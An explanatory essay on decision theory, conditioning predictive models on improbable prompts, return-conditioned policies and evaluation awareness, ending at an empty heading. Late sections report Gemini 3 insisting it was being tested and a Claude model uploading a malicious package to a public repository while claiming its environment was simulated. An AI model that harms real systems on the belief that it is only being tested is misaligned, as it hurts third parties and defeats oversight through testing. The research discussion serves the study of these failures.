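### The cosmic ray problem

The same difficulty arises when an agent predicts its own behavior. If it almost never takes an action, the most likely explanation for taking it may be a fault, unusual information, or goals that differ from the ones it thought it had. A prediction conditional on the action includes the effects of that cause as well as those of the action itself.

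*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes the agent and makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up.

Suppose the agent expects to take the $1. Then almost the only way it could end up with the $100 is through a cosmic ray. If q is the probability of a ray given that it takes the $100,

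conditional value of taking $100 = 100 − 1,000q.

With q close to 1, this is about −$900, so an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the $1. It would take the $100 only if q were below about 10%. Its prediction is accurate: because its deliberate choice is always the $1, it does pay for a check-up whenever it takes the $100, and this experience keeps confirming the prediction.

An agent that initially expected to take the $100 would treat taking the $1 as a sign of a cosmic ray, and would take the $100. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but the agent that expected to take the $100 gets $99 more each time. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss an earlier version of the problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They conclude that the conditional distribution contains spurious correlations, which reflect what could lead the agent to take the action and have no bearing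 on what the action would achieve.

### The tickle defense

Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who knows its own reasons won't make such mistakes. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, usually called the tickle defense, in the 1980s. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates it with a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke.

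Suppose someone values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. If the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking, smoking has a conditional value of −7 and not smoking −2. EDT then recommends not smoking, even though smoking is harmless. But if the gene influences smoking only by causing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has all the evidence that smoking could provide. The probability of cancer is then p whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth 1 − 10p and not smoking −10p, so EDT recommends smoking.

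*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the general argument. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the action, and S the state the agent cares about.

- The common cause can affect the action only through beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
- An agent that knows its beliefs and desires gives T a probability of 1, so P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
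- Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
- The action was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

Decision theorists say T "screens off" the action from the state. The delivery agent can achieve this by checking the weather. Once it observes that the day is clear, choosing the mountain road gives it no further evidence about storms, and it correctly predicts 40 minutes. It averages 40.1 minutes by taking the mountain road on clear days and the valley road in storms.

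The agent should also consider whose behavior its evidence describes. The 90% figure comes from human drivers who were worried about floods, and an agent that chooses roads differently has no reason to apply it to its own choices. *Functional Decision Theory* similarly objects to the smoking example, because smoking couldn't be correlated with the gene in a population of EDT agents who all refuse to smoke.

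*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the main premises of Eells's defense. One is that a rational agent knows its choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation. A cosmic ray violates that premise because it changes the action while bypassing the agent's reasons.

### Deciding and acting

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed a related test called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen action still looks best under the probabilities the agent would have after making the decision. The test separates deciding on an action from performing it.

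The best-known application of evidential decision theory (EDT) is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes only the opaque box and $11,000 given that it takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

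Suppose the agent has decided to take one box, and the predictor based its prediction on that decision. The million is almost certainly there whichever boxes the agent then takes, so taking both would be better. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the test makes EDT agree with CDT.

The test is less helpful for cosmic rays because both decisions can pass it. Suppose a ray acts after the decision, by diverting the agent's hand. An agent that has decided on the $1 would take a hand reaching for the $100 as a sign of a ray, so its decision is ratifiable. A decision to take the $100 is ratifiable by the same reasoning. The agent can choose between them by comparing the values of the decisions instead of the movements. Deciding on the $100 almost always leads to getting $100 without a check-up. But if a ray can also corrupt the decision itself, deciding on the $100 is again evidence of a ray.

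### Limits of self-knowledge

An agent may not know its own goals. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots that use their goals to calculate the value of each action, but whose model of the world doesn't include those goals. Half the robots enjoy smoking and value it at 10, while the rest value it at −1. A hunter destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each robot values being destroyed at −100. All the robots occasionally smoke at random.

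If smoke-lovers never smoked on purpose, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, so an EDT smoke-lover would start. If they smoked freely, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would stop. When half the population is of each type, they settle at the point where smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%. At a loss of 100, the extra 10 percentage points add an expected loss of 10, which exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. Smoke-lovers then smoke only about 1.5 times as often as the random rate, even though abstaining saves none of them.

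The essay describes this as a bad way to design an agent but a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems. In the comments, one reader changes the payoffs so that CDT does worse. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys them afterwards and lose 90 if they survive, and they don't mind being destroyed. A CDT robot that thinks it has an even chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at −40, so it refrains. An EDT smoke-lover treats its decision to smoke as proof of its type, expects a gain of 10 and gets it. Another reader defends the CDT robot's caution, arguing that the robot has no other way to know its type.

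Even perfect self-knowledge doesn't always help. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the program finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Given the message, paying implies that there is no scandal, and refusing implies that there is one. A program that uses EDT therefore pays, because it prefers a certain loss of $100 million to one of $150 million.

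Paying doesn't prevent any scandals. A program that always pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. One that always refuses loses an average of $0.6 million. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a smaller version of the problem, with termites, to show that neither the tickle defense nor ratifiability helps, since the agent pays even when it knows it will pay. For a program that habitually pays, refusing is the rare action, and the prediction conditional on refusing includes a scandal that refusing wouldn't cause.

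### Intervening on the action

An agent using CDT avoids all of these mistakes by treating its action as an intervention. It represents the situation as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, it removes the arrows leading into its action, sets the action to that option and works out the effects. The storm keeps its probability of 1%, the cosmic ray stays improbable and the scandal keeps the probability the agent gave it after reading the message. The agent therefore takes the mountain road, accepts the $100 and refuses to pay the researcher.

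The agent still has to use what it knows about the present situation. If it can see a storm, it should predict 70 minutes for the mountain road, not 40.3. It also needs a correct graph, which observational data alone may not be enough to determine, however much the agent has. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't obvious how to represent an action as a single point in a graph when it arises from many transistors. For example, an action that takes a lot of computing might overheat the machine, but a simplified graph could leave this out.

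CDT can also mispredict the outcomes of actions the agent doesn't expect to take. In the problem Death in Damascus, Death perfectly predicts where a person will be tomorrow and goes there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay in Damascus believes Death will be there. It holds this fixed when it imagines fleeing, so it predicts fleeing would save its life. But if it flees, Death will be in Aleppo. The interventional prediction for fleeing is favorable only while the agent doesn't expect to flee.

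In one proposal, the agent ends up uncertain about what it will do, with a 50.05% probability of staying and 49.95% of fleeing. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that this agent wouldn't pay even $1 for a truly random coin that gave it a 50% chance of escaping Death, because it already chooses as if it had that chance. The paper favors a third theory, in which an agent imagines its whole decision procedure producing a different output, so that an accurate prediction changes along with the action.

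A further objection is that CDT agents can lose money through bets. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two scenarios in which they do so voluntarily. A variant of the cosmic ray problem shows how much such losses matter for rare actions. Suppose the left path is worth 0, the right path −10 and a cosmic ray −1,000. A ray sends the agent right once in a million times, and the agent otherwise goes right once in a billion. Given that it goes right, the probability of a ray is 99.9%, so the conditional value of the right path is −1,009, while its causal value is only about −10.

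Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 0.01 if the agent goes right and pays back 0.02 if it went right because of a ray. Both EDT and CDT agents accept, since a ray is the most likely reason for going right. During the decision, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which pays the agent 0.001 if it goes right but requires it to pay 0.02 if a ray was responsible. An EDT agent refuses, but a CDT agent accepts because it imagines setting its action to "right" without making a ray more likely. If the CDT agent then goes right, it loses a total of 0.009 whether or not there was a ray.

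But it goes right only about one time in a million, so the average loss is about nine billionths of a unit per decision. For a fixed gap between the causal and conditional predictions, this kind of loss shrinks in proportion to the action's probability, so it provides the least pressure to correct predictions about the rarest actions. The bookmaker can't solve this by raising the stakes, because with a large enough reward for going right, the agent would go right deliberately, and doing so would no longer be evidence of a ray.

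### Attempts to combine the theories

Some philosophers have tried to make EDT and CDT agree by describing in more detail how an agent comes to know its own mind. In Huttegger's model, an agent repeatedly updates its beliefs as it deliberates. It becomes more likely to take whichever action currently looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference in value. Meanwhile, it learns to treat its action as irrelevant to the state of the world. Khan finds that this leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, regardless of how the learning proceeds. In a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries a penalty, the result does depend on how the learning proceeds, and the two theories agree only under further, questionable assumptions.

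Another approach treats each genuine choice as an intervention. EDT can then condition on the agent's free decision, which nothing else in the graph causes, and reach the same answers as CDT. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* identifies two gaps in this argument. First, an agent can have evidence about the effects of its choice. Suppose a pregnant woman learns that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and underweight babies do better if it is smoking. Deciding to smoke is then evidence against the condition, because smoking would explain the low weight, even though it can't prevent the condition. Second, someone can reasonably treat two causally unrelated things as correlated because of their own uncertainty.

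Stern shows that both gaps could be closed by the strong assumption that every option has the same objective chance immediately before a genuine choice. Under this assumption, no genuine choice is rare at the moment the agent makes it, however seldom the agent has made it before. Stern leaves open whether the assumption is true. A program that deterministically selects the highest-scoring option would not satisfy it.

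In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment instead proposes using both theories, starting from a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Someone who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything has to choose whether to raise an arm. Let P be the claim that the past and the laws determine that the arm will stay down. Raising it pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. CDT recommends raising the arm because that is $9 better either way. But P is false if the arm goes up and, given determinism, true if it stays down, so raising it loses $1 and keeping it down wins $1.

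Kment's rule uses EDT to the extent that facts beyond the agent's influence determine its action, and CDT to the extent that they don't:

value of a = w × (EDT's value if the action is determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if it is not).

Here w is the probability that such facts determine whether the agent takes the action, given that they at least allow it. An agent following the rule keeps its arm down in Ahmed's bet. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if it is certain that its choice is determined, and both boxes if it is certain that its choice isn't.

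Under the rule, an agent facing the $1-or-$100 problem should follow EDT and take the $1 if it is certain that its choice is determined and expects to take the $1 unless a ray strikes. But a small amount of doubt changes the answer. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that its choice is determined, and rays strike once in a million times. If its choice is determined, the facts allow it to take the $100 only when a ray strikes; otherwise, they always allow it. Assuming that they allow it therefore reduces w to about 0.1%, and taking the $100 is worth about $99. The agent would prefer the $1 only if it were more than 99.999% sure that its choice is determined. The rule therefore offers little protection to an ordinary computer program that correctly believes its code and inputs fix its choice.

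### Choosing to leave a system alone

Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that EDT can't fully reproduce causal reasoning, even if it conditions on every confounder. The argument concerns systems that work well until someone interferes. Suppose a van's automatic gearbox chooses between low gear, which suits steep roads, and high gear, which suits flat ones. Half the roads are steep, and the gearbox is right 95% of the time. If a dispatcher who can't see the road locked the van in either gear, that gear would be right only half the time.

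Leaving the gearbox alone seems not to change the chance that it's in the right gear, while locking it seems to lower that chance. Vassend proves that EDT can't express both claims as comparisons with a single overall probability, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities under each option. If the other options give less than the average, leaving the gearbox alone must give more. For instance, if the dispatcher leaves the gearbox alone 98% of the time, the overall probability of the right gear is 94.1%, so leaving it alone must count as raising the probability to 95%.

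CDT has no such difficulty, because it can compare each intervention with the undisturbed system. An evidential theorist could keep a separate distribution for the undisturbed system, but Vassend sees little reason to do so unless causation matters. They could also accept that leaving the gearbox alone is slightly good news. Vassend considers this a real drawback, although EDT would still recommend leaving it alone. The argument is therefore mainly about whether EDT can explain the choice, especially when the agent lacks precise probabilities and must reason directly from the two claims.

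A log of undisturbed driving could also mislead a planner in practice. In the log, low gear is right on 95% of the trips that use it, and the same is true of high gear. A planner that conditions on the gear would conclude that locking the gearbox does no harm, when a locked gearbox would be in the right gear only 50% of the time. Adjusting for the slope gives the correct figure, but only if the log records the slope and includes some trips on which the gearbox chose wrongly.

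## Predictive models asked to continue from unlikely events

An unusual prompt is evidence of whatever might have produced it, just as a trip over the mountain is evidence of a storm, and a predictive model continues the prompt accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues propose using this by having a user describe a situation in which a desired piece of work would exist, so that the model predicts what the work would contain.

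In one test, a GPT-3.5 model was asked to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that the problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend, has no single solution. Most documents with that title would probably continue the same way. When the document was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least seemed to attempt a solution.

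The paper gives several reasons for hope. Developers can direct the same predictor to many tasks by changing the condition. Prediction is also a simple objective, so training may be more likely to produce a model that really pursues it. Since language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, developers might not have to give up much performance. The plan is to predict only what people would write, which the paper describes as fairly safe, and to use the results to align more capable systems.

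A user can condition a predictive model only on observations. A prompt can show the model a report that claims to solve alignment, but it can't ensure that competent researchers wrote the report.

### Inferring the source

Suppose a text comes either from a genuine source or from a fabricated one, such as a short story or a test. The genuine source has a prior probability of 0.99 and would produce this text with probability 10⁻⁹. The fabricated source has a prior of 0.01 and would produce it with probability 10⁻⁵. Bayes' rule compares the products:

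- genuine: 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰
- fabricated: 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

An ideal predictor's confidence that the text comes from a fabricated source rises from 1% to 99%, so it continues the text as a story or a test would.

The predictor's confidence that a text is genuine depends on how much less likely the text is under one source than under the other. If the genuine source would produce the text with probability 10⁻⁵, the predictor would still be 99% sure that it was genuine. At 10⁻⁷, the two sources would be about equally likely. A genuine log would almost never record a twelve-minute mountain crossing, but a novelist can describe one as easily as a one-hour crossing.

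The paper applies this reasoning to several possible sources of an unlikely text. A textbook that solves alignment might be an April Fools' joke. A very unlikely text might be a prompt somebody wrote for a language model, in which case the model might simply extend the prompt. The model might also conclude that it wrote the text itself, and then almost any continuation would be a correct prediction. The paper treats these as minor problems, partly because developers have to solve the last two anyway to sell useful models.

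*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats text written by other AI systems as a much greater concern. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. As AI improves, more kinds of excellent work become better evidence of an AI author. When Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, the model ended by attributing the article to an AI writer.

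The inferred author may be a powerful AI trying to manipulate its readers, in which case the model would output its prediction of what such an AI would write. The model could do this without being especially powerful itself and without having seen text from such a system, as long as it assigned some probability to one existing. According to the paper, without safeguards the method is safe mainly if dangerous AI was already unlikely to appear.

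The paper lists two other major dangers. A prediction can influence the event it describes, as when a forecast of falling share prices makes people sell. Rewarding a predictor for accuracy may therefore favor self-fulfilling forecasts. The model may also treat its data as coming from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to supply more observations. In the example above, the odds are about 100 to 1 against a genuine source. To make the model 99% confident that the text is genuine, the extra evidence would have to be about 10,000 times more likely to appear if the source were genuine than if it were not. A developer could label all training texts with their dates and web addresses, and a user could then specify a reliable site and add weeks of news coverage. This should work well against jokes and fiction,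 which rarely come with so much supporting evidence.

Adding supporting evidence to the condition works less well if a source could fake that evidence too. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile AI already exists and would produce whatever observations the user chooses. If those observations have a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising in the ordinary way, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the hostile AI produced them. If they have a one-in-a-billion chance, the hostile AI is 1,000 times likelier than the ordinary explanation. The model's prior for such an AI therefore limits how improbable a condition can safely be. The limit is looser if the AI would be less likely to produce the chosen observations.

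Most of the other safeguards try either to lower this floor or to stay above it:

- **Describe a world with less AI.** A user could add a war that destroys the world's chip factories, which makes new AI systems less likely. But if the war has a 1% chance, it turns a one-in-a-thousand condition into a one-in-100,000 condition. The share of the hostile AI that already exists then rises from 0.1% to about 9%.
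- **Predict the past.** A model trained only on older data should give a lower probability to a powerful AI already existing, but its developer has to give up the newer data. A model trained on data up to 2022 could instead be asked about a nuclear war in 2020, but it would know that no such war took place.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The hope is that the model learns never to predict such text. A few missed documents could undo the lesson, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
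- **Split the work into short, separate tasks.** Each task needs a less surprising condition, but the risks add up. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a user should expect one such case per 1,000 runs. Using one run's output as the next run's prompt makes matters worse, because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year.
- **Ask for less.** A user can try increasingly ambitious conditions and stop when the results no longer improve. This avoids unnecessary risk, but work beyond the ability of any group of people remains out of reach.

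Even with all these safeguards, the model might treat its data as coming from a simulation. This possibility sets another floor, which predicting the past doesn't lower. Hubinger and colleagues expect that dealing with it will require tools for inspecting how the model represents the source of its data.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

In the cases so far, the user supplied the unlikely text, but a model that acts also writes part of the text it conditions on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can lead to "self-delusion".

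They describe two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, without the hidden information, correctly learns that

P(prize | box 1 opened) = P(prize | box 2 opened) = 1.

To imitate the expert, the model picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is 50%. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice isn't. The correct prediction treats the choice as an intervention:

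P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Rare actions can cause especially large errors of this kind. If a sequence model trained on the log from the storm example happens to pick the mountain road, and nothing in its input reveals the weather, its estimate of the chance of a storm rises from 1% to 90%.

The error can persist even when the model observes the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that picks machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice multiplies its odds that machine 3 is best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the model multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third. The two updates together double the odds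 that machine 3 is best, even though it failed to pay. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, it makes only the second update, so a loss correctly lowers the odds.

In three sample runs of 20 rounds each, the model that conditioned on its own choices settled on the wrong machine twice, while the model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. These runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the first model kept repeating its mistakes.

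Language models also base their predictions on text they have already generated. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

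*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how strongly an agent can respond to a claim in its own reasoning. The researchers interrupted an agent that was choosing moves on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that, on another look, its second-choice move was correct. They analyzed the 201 cases in which the agent made a different move without the insertion. The agent switched to the inserted move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. The sentence contained no new information about the grid. The switching fits the account of Ortega and colleagues, although the agent may also have learned that second thoughts are usually worth following.

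One remedy is to change how the model is trained. After the model chooses an action, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done. Training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability, but the episode continues from the model's own action. This teaches the model not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden facts.

This requires an expert who is available during training. With a fixed log, the model may choose an action other than the recorded one, and the log doesn't include what would have happened next. Another trajectory that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues therefore called learning from a fixed log an open problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. The problem is small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

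Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues found that a model can also learn from its own attempts. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a lock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches stayed the same in every game, while those of the other five varied and were known only to the experts. The model learned to predict success after setting the last switches, even when it was guessing. Further training on its own games, with failures labeled as failures, cut the KL divergence between its predictions and the real results from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training corrected its overconfidence but gave it no information about the hidden settings.

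### Conditioning on a high return

Some sequence models take the desired result as part of the prompt. The best-known is the Decision Transformer, which learns from trajectories labeled with their return, meaning the total reward. To use it, someone asks for a high return, and the model predicts the action that usually came before such a return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the resulting policy using Bayes' rule. For a single decision, it is

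P(a | return) = b(a) × P(return | a) / P(return).

Suppose a gamble returns 100 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise, an average of −8.9, while the alternative always returns 5. A model conditioned on a return of 100 always gambles, because only the gamble can produce 100. This happens even if the behavior policy gambled only once in a thousand decisions. The model's average return is 13.9 lower than if it had chosen the alternative.

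A more modest target would avoid the mistake here, but not in every environment. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes an environment in which a safe action always returns 1, while one gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contains both actions equally often, a model asked for a return of 1 will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. More data would not help, because the model is correctly predicting which actions came before a return of 1.

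"You Can't Count on Luck" (Paster et al., 2022) proves that a model that chooses actions by predicting what an agent did in trajectories that reached a goal can reliably achieve that goal only if learning that a trajectory reached it would not change predictions of how the environment responds to each action. If a return (total reward) of 100 is only possible by winning a gamble, it fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off. An action's average return passes because it doesn't depend on luck.

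Their method, ESPER, therefore conditions on average returns. One neural network sorts trajectories into groups, and another predicts the environment's next response. Training penalizes the first network if its groups help the second one, which keeps the groups from separating lucky trajectories from unlucky ones. The groups also have to help predict the agent's actions, which stops the first network from putting every trajectory in one group. ESPER then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the example, every gamble would ideally get the label −8.9, including the lucky ones.

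Paster and colleagues compared the best performance of ESPER, ordinary return conditioning and CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't. Its policies provably achieve the returns they are conditioned on, and it outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. But it was still poor at combining the good parts of several mediocre trajectories.

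*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the method's safety depends on what it conditions on. If the condition is success at the task itself, imitating the actions from successful trajectories can never lower the success rate, at least with exact probabilities. To use this result when returns vary, a developer can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the example, −10 becomes 0, the sure 5 becomes 0.136 and 100 becomes 1. The gamble then succeeds 1% of the time and the sure option 13.6%. If the data contains both equally often, a policy conditioned on success takes the sure option 93% of the time.

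The drawback is that good but rare actions become more likely only slowly. The new policy multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate divided by the overall success rate. If the van always arrived on time over the mountain and half the time through the valley, the probability of choosing the mountain route would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Developers can speed this up by counting only high returns as successes. Russo shows in an example with 100 actions that a moderately high threshold improves the result, but a very high one leads to the selection of volatile actions with poor average returns.

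Even without luck in the environment, a model conditioned on success can be too cautious about its own future actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues describe a game in which players choose a heart or a diamond three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond wins only if the next two choices are also diamonds. Random players who start with a diamond do this a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the random players who win started with a heart. A model trained on those players and conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose two more diamonds if it started with one.

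Retraining the model on its own wins helps here too. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if every action starts with a positive probability. When the model went first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

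### How language models respond to improbable prompts

All of this assumes that the model makes good predictions from its training data. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might instead be, for example, a loose collection of heuristics. They are also unsure whether models still behave as predictors after developers fine-tune them using human ratings. If the models don't, the paper's safeguards no longer apply.

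*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives one reason to doubt models' predictions about unlikely events. It tests whether models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. In a hard version of the test, a car might get a parking ticket from a brake in the impossible sentence and from an explorer in the improbable one. Every model gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. The probabilities seem to have depended more on word association than on whether the event could happen. However, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) finds that models' internal representations do reflect human judgments of plausibility, so these representations may contain information that the output probabilities don't.

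Models sometimes infer an artificial source from an unlikely prompt, though not always sensibly. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100, and it didn't reject an article for reporting snow in New York in July.

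In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release. According to Storyboard18, the model insisted that the year was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. This was a poor inference, because people always use a model after its developers have collected its training data. The essay *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often wrongly inferred that it was being tested. The model could also reproduce a string that benchmark authors include in their files to help developers exclude those files from training data. If Google trained the model on many benchmarks, that might have raised its prior for being in a test.

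A model can also reasonably suspect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. The reasoning in the source calculation applies here too, because such tasks are rare in ordinary use but common in safety tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance using the internal activations of each of six models. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

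Researchers are therefore trying to make tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a simulator drafts several next steps, revises them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and continues with the most realistic one. The researchers also ran coding tests inside software that imitates a real deployment. Combining the two techniques made the tests harder to recognize than either did alone. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested a similar filter for prompts but doubted that it could hide every clue, since some features of the real world are easier to check than to fake.

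As tests become more realistic, convincing details become weaker evidence that a situation is real. The AI company Anthropic made this point in July 2026 about cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated.

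Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but later found this explanation inadequate. Researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the copies identified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model had identified only 1% as such in its reasoning during the incident. Some of that gap could be reasonable, because the copies had not seen the earlier context, including the claim that there was no internet access.

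A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a sincere mistake about the source. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes editing the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then rerunning the model from points in that transcript. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

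## Forecasts and markets about options unlikely to be chosen

Forecasters who work for a reward have a further reason to be wrong about options that nobody will take. When a decision-maker asks for a forecast of each option and chooses the option that looks best, only that option produces a result, so nobody can check the forecasts for the rejected options, even though those forecasts helped settle the choice.

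### Why a false forecast can pay

Suppose the delivery firm asks a consultant for the chance that a van will arrive by noon on each road. The firm then picks a road and pays the consultant according to the forecast p for that road:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)².

This is the quadratic scoring rule. It is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters who can't influence the choice maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who honestly reports a probability q expects to score q² + (1 − q)².

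The consultant believes the van has a 60% chance of arriving by noon through the valley and a 10% chance over the mountain. If the consultant reports this honestly, the firm sends the van through the valley, and the consultant's expected score is 0.52. If the consultant instead claims the valley route has only a 5% chance, the firm chooses the mountain road and the expected score rises to 0.82, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success. The van will probably be late, and because it didn't go through the valley, the firm never learns that the valley forecast was false.

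Markets have the same problem. In a common prediction market design, a trader who replaces the current forecast earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use a separate prediction market for each option and cancel all trades on the options not taken. He later called government by such markets futarchy.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees with the wind forecast but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed and the company cancels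 the solar market. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm had described this kind of manipulation in 2010 and shown that no scoring rule can give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option if the forecasts fully determine the choice. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades in a cancelled market have no financial effect on the trader, so a trader loses nothing on a false forecast that stops the option from being chosen. But if another trader corrected the wind forecast and the company chose wind after all, the liar would lose 0.32 on average.

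### Giving every option a chance

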